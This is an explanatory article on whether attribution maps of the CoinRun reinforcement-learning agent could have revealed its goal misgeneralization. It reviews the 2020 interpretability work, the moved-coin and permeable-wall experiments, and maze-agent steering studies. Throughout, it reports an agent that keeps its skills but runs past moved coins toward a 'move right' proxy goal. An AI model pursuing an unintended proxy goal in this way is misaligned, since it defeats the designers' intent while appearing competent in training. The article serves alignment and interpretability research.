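# Can saliency maps reveal goal misgeneralization? The CoinRun interpretability test

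## The CoinRun agent and the goal it learned

CoinRun is a platform video game in which a character runs from left to right, jumps over hazards and picks up a coin at the end of the level. Researchers use it to study reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The game has also become a standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. When the coin is moved away from the far right, an agent trained on ordinary levels often runs or jumps past it and continues to the right-hand end.

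Before anyone published that result, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had closely studied a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Among much else, they found a feature that responds to coins. A feature is a direction in the activity of a hidden layer that responds to something recognisable. Their article dealt with unmodified levels, where the agent almost always got the coin. On levels with moved coins, the same agent runs past them unless it happens to bump into them. So a network can respond to coins while the agent it controls fails to go after them, and it is not obvious whether anyone could have predicted this failure from the 2020 pictures.

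### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well an agent performs on levels it has never played. A program generates each level from a numeric seed, so the supply of levels is practically endless. The character starts at the far left and the single coin sits at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin (10 points in several later experiments).

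Cobbe and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same generator. This was suitable for measuring skill, but it also meant that the coin was always at the far right. An agent that aimed for the coin would therefore have scored the same in every test as one that aimed for the end of the level.

The agents in the main CoinRun studies learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an "actor-critic" algorithm. The network takes in one image of the game, passes it through shared layers of visual processing, and produces two outputs. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each available move, and the agent's next move is a random draw from those probabilities. The value function, or critic, gives a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come:

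$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor (0.999 in these experiments) that makes later rewards count for less. A coin 100 steps away counts for about 90% as much as a coin within reach. The estimate should therefore rise as the character nears the end of a training level, and in those levels getting closer to the end always means getting closer to the coin.

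During training, the agent plays for a while, then PPO compares what followed each move with what the value function had predicted. It adjusts the network to make moves that turned out better than predicted more likely, while discouraging any single update from changing the policy very much. After training, the policy chooses moves without using the value estimate. The two outputs can therefore disagree, so a saliency map for the value estimate may not show what drives the agent's behavior.

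Hilton and colleagues studied a network whose outputs share every layer except the last, which has ten units, one for the value and nine for the moves. The network has no memory and takes a single 64 by 64 pixel frame as input. After about 2 billion training steps, it failed about 1 level in 200. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which made the CoinRun failure well known, also used a shared image-processing network, but with a separate small network on top of it for each output.

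### Skill and goal

An agent can do badly in an unfamiliar setting because it stops playing well, which is a loss of capability. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrated this with a CoinRun agent whose observations they had corrupted by changing the contrast. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still dodges enemies and clears gaps, but it heads for the wrong place.

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the paper, called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure". It argued for treating the two failures separately because they carry different risks. An incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent agent with the wrong objective can use its competence to reach arbitrarily bad states.

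Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when describing the system as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. They do not assume that the network stores the goal anywhere, so there may be no stored goal for a saliency map to reveal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, wrote the definition in symbols. Let $R$ be the intended reward and $R'$ some other reward, let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training levels and $\mathcal{E}'$ the new ones, and let $\pi^{R}$ stand for a policy that maximises $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes its goal if there is an $R'$ such that

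$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \quad \text{and} \quad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

In CoinRun, $R$ rewards touching the coin and $R'$ rewards reaching the right-hand end of the level. The two agree on every training level, so the training reward cannot favour one over the other. Which one the agent follows depends on the inductive biases of the network and the learning algorithm. Koch and colleagues suspected that the agent learns to head for the end of the level because "move right" is a simple rule.

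### Moving the coin

For the behavioural test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. They then ran it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and went on to the end of the level.

The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately: runs where the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level, and runs where it missed the coin but still reached the end. Only the second kind is evidence that the agent learned the wrong goal.

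The count of missed coins needs a baseline, because a coin often lies directly in the agent's path and even an agent indifferent to coins will collect many of them. The 2022 paper includes an "invisible coin" baseline, which measures how often the agent misses the coin when it cannot see it. This is a good control because it hides the coin without changing the agent's skill. Even the agent trained without randomly placed coins missed visible coins somewhat less often than this baseline. That is consistent with a weak pull towards visible coins, much weaker than a coin-seeking agent would show.

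Koch and colleagues also varied the training levels, placing the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of them. Moving it in just 2% of levels cut the rate of goal failures to roughly a third. So the network could learn to go for the coin when training included a few levels in which doing so made a difference.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their agent also headed for the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle, so the failure is evidently not specific to PPO. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. Varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough to produce an agent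 that found coins anywhere.

Armstrong and colleagues kept the original training recipe and tested on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude baseline that picks at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%.

On that many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be sampling noise, but it does not necessarily mean that the agent was seeking coins. The trained agent has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it passes more of the places where a coin might be. Armstrong and colleagues checked by watching it play, and in one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Their baseline is a weaker control than the invisible coin because it changes the player's skill as well as its goal. Their percentages are also not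 comparable with those in the 2022 paper.

Another way to tell whether an agent has lost skill or is pursuing a different goal is to score it on the proxy objective, the unintended goal that matched the intended one in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses this check in other experiments on goal misgeneralization. The researchers took levels where the two goals differ and measured how much reward each policy would have earned under the proxy, which they had never used as a training reward. Policies that did badly on the intended goal did well on the proxy, so they still had enough skill to pursue a goal.

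Shah and colleagues set a stricter condition. The agent must also be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would get it to do so. Results from Armstrong and colleagues give some reason to think CoinRun agents meet this condition. Their method infers candidate rewards from unlabelled images and asks a person to choose between them. It included only 100,000 steps of training on levels where the coin had been moved, and the resulting agent got the coin 71.70% of the time.

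In a later replication of the 2020 finding, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a PPO agent call on an expert whenever its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. The agent called most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level, which makes the 2020 finding look stranger.

They then trained a second program to decide when to call the expert. Working from raw images, this program called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when one wasn't. Working from the agent's internal representation, it called 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% without. Trinh and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The inference is indirect, since a program can fail to use information that is present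 in its input. They also studied a different network from the one in which Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature, and looked at a layer near its output. A network could well detect coins in its early layers and make little use of them in later ones.

### What an attribution map is

An attribution map, or saliency map, shows how much each part of an image contributes to one chosen output of a network. For a CoinRun agent, that output might be the value estimate or the score for "jump right". Bright patches on the coin mean that the coin's pixels matter to that output in that frame.

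The simplest version asks how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, developed it for networks that classify photographs. Near a particular image $x_0$, they approximate the network's output $F$ by a linear function, whose weights are the gradient:

$$F(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

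Each pixel's brightness in the map is the size of its entry in $w$ (for a colour image, the largest of its three colour entries). If the entry is large, a small change to that pixel would change the output a lot. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

A gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the image, so it can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises in step with its input from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns the input no importance, although increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

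Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$, adding up the gradients on the way. The share of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a share of 1, the full change in the output. This holds generally. The shares always sum to the output minus its baseline value:

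$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It means the map fully accounts for one output on one image, relative to the chosen baseline.

Hilton and colleagues applied the method to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. They split the value function into two stages, $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the layer's activity and $F$ is the rest of the network, and took zero activity as the baseline:

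$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the parts sum to $V(x) - F(0)$. Each part belongs to a position and a channel in the layer, so the map can show where in the frame the credit falls and which feature it falls on. Positive parts raise the value estimate and negative parts lower it. Langosco and colleagues used the simpler pixel gradient for the maps in their 2022 paper. The paper also includes a test with an end wall that the agent could walk through.

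That team had already watched their agent miss moved coins before they made maps of it, so they knew what to look for. The case is harder for someone who doesn't. Suppose a person has recordings of the agent on ordinary training levels, with attribution maps for as many of those frames as they like, but has only seen the agent meet coins at the far right. Could that person have predicted that the agent would run past a moved coin?

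## What the attribution maps showed

Hilton and colleagues made the maps in their 2020 article on ordinary levels, where the coin raises the network's estimate of success, as it should. A person with only recordings and maps from such levels would have found little to worry about. Researchers made two more sets of maps after they knew that the agent runs past moved coins. In the 2021 set, the moved coin mostly lost its positive credit, and in the 2022 set, the wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin. The coin findings in all three sets concern the value estimate, which does not choose the agent's moves.

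### Ordinary levels

The 2020 network has five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the third because they found features in the others much harder to interpret. This layer has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the frame. They calculated integrated gradients of the value estimate at this layer, approximating the integral with ten points along the path. Since the only reward is for the coin, the value estimate amounts to a slightly discounted probability of completing the level, so readers can interpret the credit in the maps as percentage points of expected success.

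Thirty-two channels at every position are too many to look at, so they grouped them with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They took a few thousand frames from the agent's play and arranged the attributions in a large table $M$, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. NMF approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

$$M \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad H \ge 0$$

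Each row of $H$ is a feature, defined as a weighted mix of channels, and $W$ gives the amount of each feature at each position. Because no entry is negative, features can add but not cancel, which tends to produce features that match separate objects. Attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues split them into positive and negative parts and stacked these as separate rows. Each resulting feature was close to a single channel.

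They ran NMF on the attributions, though for some pictures they ran it on the layer's activity instead. Using attributions favours features that affect the value estimate over features that the network computes but hardly uses. They labelled each feature by hand after looking at the image patches where it responded most strongly. In one frame, reduced to four features, the labels were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Attribution was usually positive for coins and negative for enemies.

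There is also some evidence for the coin's role that doesn't depend on the labels. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. Hilton and colleagues traced the jump to a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background, which the network had treated as a coin. However, the shape was next to a wall, where coins are in training, so the same shape in the middle of a level might have had no effect.

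Another picture in the article shows what the coin feature responds to at each position in the frame, and its left half is mostly blank. The agent always appears in the centre of the frame and the coin is always further right, so the network had never seen a coin in the left half. This is probably the best clue in the 2020 material. A careful reader could have inferred from it that the recordings contained no evidence about coins in other places, but not what the agent would do when it encountered one there.

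The maps did expose a different flaw in training. When Hilton and colleagues trained networks on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level and the maps attributed it to irrelevant background objects, which suggests that the networks had memorised how long each level takes. Two such networks completed 62% and 64% of unseen levels, while networks trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99%. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The researchers acknowledged that their scoring was subjective and not fully blind, and called the results illustrative.

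Credit on background scenery is obviously wrong, but people expect an agent that wants coins to place credit on a coin, so the same kind of inspection would find nothing wrong with the CoinRun agent. Hilton and colleagues also suggested that interpretable features tend to form only for things that vary enough in training. CoinRun varies the layout of its levels a great deal but always puts the coin at the end. If they are right, there was little reason to expect a feature that detects coins wherever they are.

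### The coin and the wall

The 2020 article came close to describing the problem when it discussed attributions with the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature raised the value estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. The researchers' best guess was that some things in the game nearly always occur together, in which case training determines their combined effect but not how the network divides that effect between them. One of their examples was coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level.

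Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. One network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate on training levels, where the coin and the wall appear together, but their estimates differ when the two appear separately. The table shows the change in the estimate for each network, and for a third, not in the 2020 article, that adds 2 points only when it detects both.

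| Rule | Coin and wall together | Coin in mid-level | Wall without a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the coin, 1 for the wall | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 for the coin, −1 for the wall | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 only if both are present | +2 | 0 | 0 |

An attribution map from an ordinary level would distinguish the first two networks, since it would show credits of 1 and 1 for one network and credits of 3 and −1 for the other. So when effects are additive, the map predicts how moving the coin will affect the value estimate.

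It fails to do so for the third network. Write its rule as $2cw$, where $c$ and $w$ are 1 if the coin and the wall are present and 0 if they are absent. Integrated gradients raises both from 0 to 1 together, and the coin's share is

$$\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial (2cw)}{\partial c}\right|_{c=w=\alpha} d\alpha = \int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 1$$

By symmetry, the wall's share is also 1, so the map is identical to the first network's, even though the first network assigns 1 point to a coin in mid-level and the third assigns it nothing. More maps of levels where the coin and wall appear together can't distinguish the two networks, so the coin has to be moved away from the wall.

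### The same network with the coin moved

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, did move it. (The first name is the forum username of Jack Koch.) They used the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, which ignored moved coins just as their own agent did. This removes an easy way of reconciling the two results, which would be to say that the 2020 network was a better one that had learned to want coins.

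They wanted to know whether the value function still assigned high value to the coin while the policy ignored it, or whether both ignored it. They applied the 2020 tools to the moved-coin levels and found that the coin generally no longer had any positive attribution. A rule that counts coins only near the end of a level would produce this result, but neither of the additive rules in the table would, because both give some credit to a coin in mid-level.

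They then repeated the search for features on the moved-coin levels. The 2020 analysis of ordinary levels had found one feature that clearly corresponded to coins. This time, several features had many coins among their strongest examples, some mixed with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground, but none appeared to detect coins independently of context. jbkjr and Langosco called these results "somewhat inconclusive". The network seemed sensitive to the coin in some way, but they could not say how.

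They got a clearer answer from a simpler method, plotting the value estimate over one whole episode with a moved coin and looking at the frames where it changed. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. They concluded that the policy and value function had both learned the proxy. That is a reasonable reading of the plot, but it covers only one episode, and the commenter adamShimi asked whether they had tried others. adamShimi also doubted that the feature comparison could be evidence against the 2020 features, because the comparison used different levels.

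### Hilton's objections

Jacob Hilton, the 2020 article's lead author, replied in a comment on the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he criticized the interpretability experiments. His criticisms make the result about missing credit much weaker than it looks.

The moved-coin levels differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. The 2020 network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the agent's speed in two small squares at the top left of each frame. The moved-coin levels came from a slightly different, later version without the squares. The 2020 coin feature also responds strongly to one of those squares when it is white, which means the agent is moving right at full speed. The network was therefore missing an input it normally uses, which could partly explain the odd attributions.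 Hilton pointed out that weights for both versions were public, so anyone could test this.

Another difficulty is that the 2021 analysis used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to calculate their attributions. NMF keeps only the few features that account for most of the attribution, so if the coin's attribution shrank without disappearing, the coin feature might have been left out. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels, then measuring the attribution of those same features when the coin moves.

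If the credit really did fall, it could have fallen for two reasons. A feature's attribution is its activity multiplied by the average sensitivity of the value estimate to that activity. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or they might respond as usual while the later layers make less use of the response. The first would mean that the network partly fails to detect moved coins, and the second that it detects them but the value estimate does not depend on them. Only the second fits the usual picture of an agent that sees the coin and runs past it anyway. Hilton thought the cause was probably a mixture of the two.

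The network's design allows for the first explanation. Given the filter and pooling sizes that Hilton and colleagues list, each unit in the third convolutional layer receives input from a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, more than a third of the frame's width. A unit centred on a coin at the end of a level can therefore also respond to part of the wall. The feature that the researchers labelled a coin feature could partly be a feature for coins beside walls.

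Hilton's last point was that the example images show only the strongest responses, so a feature that gives coins a small weight can still have coins in most of its examples. The 2020 work had a similar case, in which a feature's examples all contained buzzsaws but the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. The fact that coins appeared in the examples for several features in 2021 is therefore weak evidence that the network had spread its detection of coins across them.

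These checks would take little effort, but nobody appears to have published them. Later work on related networks has addressed other questions. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) produced attribution maps for five CoinRun agents, one of them trained with PPO, to compare training methods. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent from the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization in much more detail, but that agent looks for cheese in a maze instead of playing CoinRun.

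### Pixel gradients

For the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues made new maps of their own agent. They had trained and tested it on the same version of CoinRun, so the problem of the missing squares does not arise. Lee Sharkey, who ran these experiments, used pixel gradients of the value estimate, averaged over the three colour channels. This method does not involve choosing a hidden layer or using NMF, so it also avoids the worry about selecting features, but the maps do not show which internal features contribute to the value estimate.

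The end wall had large attributions on both training levels and moved-coin levels, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. The signs of the attributions were again hard to understand, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value estimate, so the researchers looked only at size. They write in the main text that the wall is highlighted at least as much as the coin. In the caption to the maps, they write that the wall appears more important, but that the coin might still matter somewhat and the maps alone cannot settle more than this.

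The way the maps were processed also justifies their caution. Sharkey divided each map by its own largest value, so brightness is relative to the rest of the frame. A coin that looks bright in mid-level may have a tiny gradient if nothing else in the frame has a larger one, and its brightness can't be compared with that of a coin in another frame. The maps were also blurred with something close to a plain average over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels. On a frame only 64 pixels wide, this mixes the attribution of neighbouring objects, such as the coin and the end wall beside it in training levels. Averaging over colours can also hide attribution, since a positive gradient in one colour cancels a negative one in another.

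Pixel gradients also have the weakness that integrated gradients was designed to fix. If the network's response to a coin has levelled off, the coin can look faint on the map even when it matters. Langosco and colleagues used the maps only as supporting evidence. They first compared the value estimates for frames with and without a coin, then used the maps to help identify what made the estimate high at the end of a level.

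### The policy

Rohin Shah summarised the 2021 results for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. He wrote that the 2020 tools had shown that "the policy and value function" pay much more attention to the right-hand wall than to the coin. This wording, which he had earlier posted as a draft under the forum post, claims more than the experiments support. The forum post and the 2022 paper report attributions only for the value function, and their evidence about the policy comes from watching the agent play. Even for the value function, the 2021 evidence that the wall mattered more came mainly from the plot of a single episode.

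The difference matters because the policy, not the value estimate, determines the moves that take the agent past the coin. The researchers could have mapped the policy's score for "right" or "jump right" in the same way. If the coin had received no credit for any move, even on ordinary levels where it was plainly visible, that would have been a more direct warning than anything in the maps of the value estimate.

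Such a map might still have missed the goal itself, because the credits explain a move's score only relative to the baseline of zero activity. If the network favours "right" whatever is on the screen, that preference is already in the baseline, and no part of the image gets credit for it. The map would show the buzzsaws and gaps that make the agent change what it is doing, but not why it was heading right. Pixel gradients would also miss this preference, because the gradient of a constant is zero. A constant preference for moving right is close to what Koch and colleagues suspected the agent had learned.

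An unfinished draft, *Saliency as causality*, does address the agent's actions. Its approach is to train a network that simulates the game with the agent inside it, then use gradients through the simulation to find what caused the agent to act as it did at a given moment. The planned opening figure is a saliency map of this kind for CoinRun, but the draft has only a placeholder for it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, still considered it an open question whether anyone could have foreseen the failure with the 2020 techniques. *200 COP in MI*, part of a series he began in December 2022, lists building on those techniques to predict the CoinRun misgeneralization as an unsolved problem.

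## What changing the game and the network showed

Langosco and colleagues learned more about their CoinRun agent by changing the game than by making attribution maps. They compared the agent's value estimates with and without a coin in view, and separately let it walk through the wall at the end of the level. The results suggest that the value function had learned to assign high value to the end wall, while the policy just moved the agent right. A map of the value estimate therefore could not have shown what the agent would do.

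### Removing the coin and opening the wall

Langosco and colleagues averaged the value estimates for 950 frames from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The average was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The frames from the end of the level matter most because the wall is there with or without the coin. If the value function had needed to detect both the wall and the coin, as one network in the toy example did, its estimate would have been lower without the coin. The test compares averages, so it could miss an effect that is positive in some frames and negative in others. It also provides little evidence about the 2020 network, where a coin-like patch of background had raised the estimate.

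The comparison also helps in interpreting the 2022 attribution maps, in which the coin occasionally stood out. A pixel gradient can be large on a coin even if removing the whole coin would barely change the estimate.

The second experiment tested whether the agent was heading for the tall wall at the end of the level or just heading right. Both goals produce the same behavior in ordinary CoinRun, because the level stops at the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. If the policy matched the value function, the agent should have stayed at the wall or returned to it after passing through.

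The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked at around time step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. The agent then moved on to places with lower estimates. If it stopped at the wall even 2.6% of the time, 114 passes in a row would occur in fewer than 1 in 20 such experiments.

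The researchers concluded that the critic's proxy was the wall and the actor's was "move right", which they called a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". This refines the 2021 account by jbkjr and Langosco, who said that both outputs favoured the proxy over the coin but did not distinguish two proxies.

The agent had probably never learned to stop, because in training the episode ends when it touches the coin, so it never had a reason to stand still beside the wall. Even so, "move right" still predicts its behaviour better than "reach the wall", which makes it the better description of the agent's goal if a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour.

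Langosco and colleagues attribute the split to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. A likely reason is their different tasks. The value function has to output higher numbers near the end of a level than near the start, so it needs a visible sign of how close the end is, and the wall is a good one. The policy can do well with nearly the same action preferences in every frame, as long as it also avoids hazards.

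This limits what any map of the critic can reveal. Someone who saw the wall highlighted and took it for the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop there, and been wrong all 114 times. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even when the critic has learned the true value function. In that case, a map of the critic could look normal while the agent pursued a different goal.

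### Why a map of the policy could miss "move right"

Mapping the policy would avoid that problem, but the map would still assign no attribution to a constant preference for moving right. jbkjr and Langosco called "move right" an "action space proxy", a simple preference among moves that does not correspond to any simple feature of the image, such as a yellow coin.

Let $F(x)$ be the network's score for "right" minus its score for "left" on image $x$. The policy turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so $e^{F(x)}$ gives the odds of right against left. Now split the preference into a constant and a part that depends on the image:

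$$F(x) = b + g(x)$$

Choose $b$ so that $g$ is zero at the baseline image $x'$. Pixel gradients and integrated gradients then depend only on $g$:

$$\nabla F(x) = \nabla g(x), \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x') = g(x)$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose $g$ is −2 when a buzzsaw is just ahead and 0 otherwise, and three agents differ only in $b$.

| Constant preference | Odds of right to left, clear path | Odds of right to left, buzzsaw ahead | Credit on the buzzsaw |
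|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 3$ | 20 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | −2 |
| $b = 0$ | 1 to 1 | 1 to 7.4 | −2 |
| $b = -3$ | 1 to 20 | 1 to 148 | −2 |

On a clear path, the first agent runs right, the second has no preference and the third runs left, but their saliency maps are all blank. When a buzzsaw appears, the three maps are still identical. Each correctly shows that the buzzsaw counts against moving right, but a reader still couldn't tell which way the agent was heading.

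The constant is the network's output at the baseline, so researchers could easily obtain it and print it next to the map. However, the baseline is a black image, which is nothing like a frame of the game, so the output there may not match the agent's preference in play. A strong preference for "right" would also not be alarming on its own, because an agent whose goal was the coin would have good reason to run right on training levels until the coin came into view.

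The argument fails if something visible triggers the preference. The network might score "right" highly because it detects the ground, or the character, which appears in the centre of every CoinRun frame. The preference would then be part of $g$, and a saliency map would attribute it to the ground or the character. However, a bright patch on the character could easily be mistaken for a sign that the network is tracking the character's position.

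Attribution to a hidden layer, the method Hilton and colleagues used, is also a partial exception. It can assign credit to a constant that enters the network before that layer, because the constant becomes part of the layer's activity, but a constant added later stays in the baseline. The published experiments do not show which applies to the CoinRun agents.

### Editing the CoinRun network

Researchers can also edit the network and see how the agent then plays, as Hilton and colleagues did in 2020 to check their own maps. They found features using maps of the value estimate, but the policy and value outputs share all the layers they edited, so an edit also affects the agent's moves.

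They took the direction $v$ that represents a feature in the third convolutional layer and removed it from the layer's activity before the next layer could use it. They did this by multiplying the next layer's weights by the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which deletes whatever lies along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Since each feature was close to a single channel, this was roughly the same as disconnecting that channel.

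In tests of each network on 10,000 levels, removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies moving left stayed at 0.16%. Removing the feature for enemies moving left raised those failures from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures caused by enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

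So the features identified from the maps did affect behaviour, and in a fairly specific way, but the network evidently had other ways to detect buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit produced only about 39% of the increase in these failures that invisibility caused, and repeated editing never got much beyond half without damaging other abilities.

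Hilton and colleagues did not report editing the coin feature, and neither did the 2021 post or the 2022 paper. The experiment would have been useful because anyone could have run it in 2020 on ordinary levels, without suspecting that the agent ignored moved coins. The overall success rate would have been a poor measure, since an agent that could no longer detect the coin might keep running right and hit it anyway. A better test would have been whether the edit changed the probabilities of the agent's moves in frames with a coin in view. Little change would have been a reason to doubt that the coin was guiding the agent, although the network might have had a second way to detect coins.

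### Cheese in a maze

The most detailed study of the internals of a misgeneralizing agent from the 2022 project concerns a different game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examined an agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. The researchers chose this network because they knew it misgeneralized. Two later studies of maze agents also began from the known failure, so none of the three tested whether someone could have discovered it by examining the network's internals. The 2020 edits to the CoinRun network did not start from a known wrong goal, but they involved hazards that the agent already handled well.

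This agent's goal is more mixed than the CoinRun agent's. In mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Agents trained with the cheese in a single corner square, or within a 2 by 2 region, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area. Those agents are arguably a closer comparison to the CoinRun agent, because the coin was always at the end of the level during its training. The findings about the 5 by 5 agent may therefore not carry over to CoinRun.

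The researchers found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracks the position of the cheese. They picked these channels out by eye, then tested them by resampling, which meant replacing the channels' activity in one maze with their activity from another. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

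Averaged over every square in a maze, the difference was smaller. Resampling the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese position was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. Resampling 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. According to the forum version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, considered this result somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the channels carried only the cheese's position. The average gives corridors with no real choice the same weight as forks, so it may understate the effect at the forks.

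The researchers could also use the channels to steer the mouse. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of these channels, to a large positive value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways. The mouse was harder to steer towards places far from the route to the top-right corner.

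The researchers also tried to weaken each goal. They recorded the layer's activity in a maze with and without cheese, took the difference, and subtracted it as the agent moved around. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. For the top-right corner, they took the difference in activity between a maze and an altered version in which the agent could reach a point higher up. Adding this difference drew the agent more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The intended goal was easier to suppress than the unintended one, which someone checking for misgeneralization would most want to find.

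### Knowing where the cheese is

A commenter on the forum version questioned whether the channels had anything to do with motivation, since they might only encode where the cheese is. In that case, moving the signal would redirect the agent without changing its goal, just as a false address changes where someone goes but not what they want.

Some of the project's own evidence supports this reading. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese from the maze, though not in every maze. A difference computed in one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. One would expect both results if the subtraction hides cheese at a particular place.

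One of the researchers replied that any motivation in a network must consist of mechanical steps that are not themselves motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the computation that draws the agent towards a target that moves with the cheese, and they counted the channels as belonging to that part. Another said different channels seemed to start computations that encourage the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The commenter agreed that motivation has to reduce to simpler things, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over an agent capable of complicated plans.

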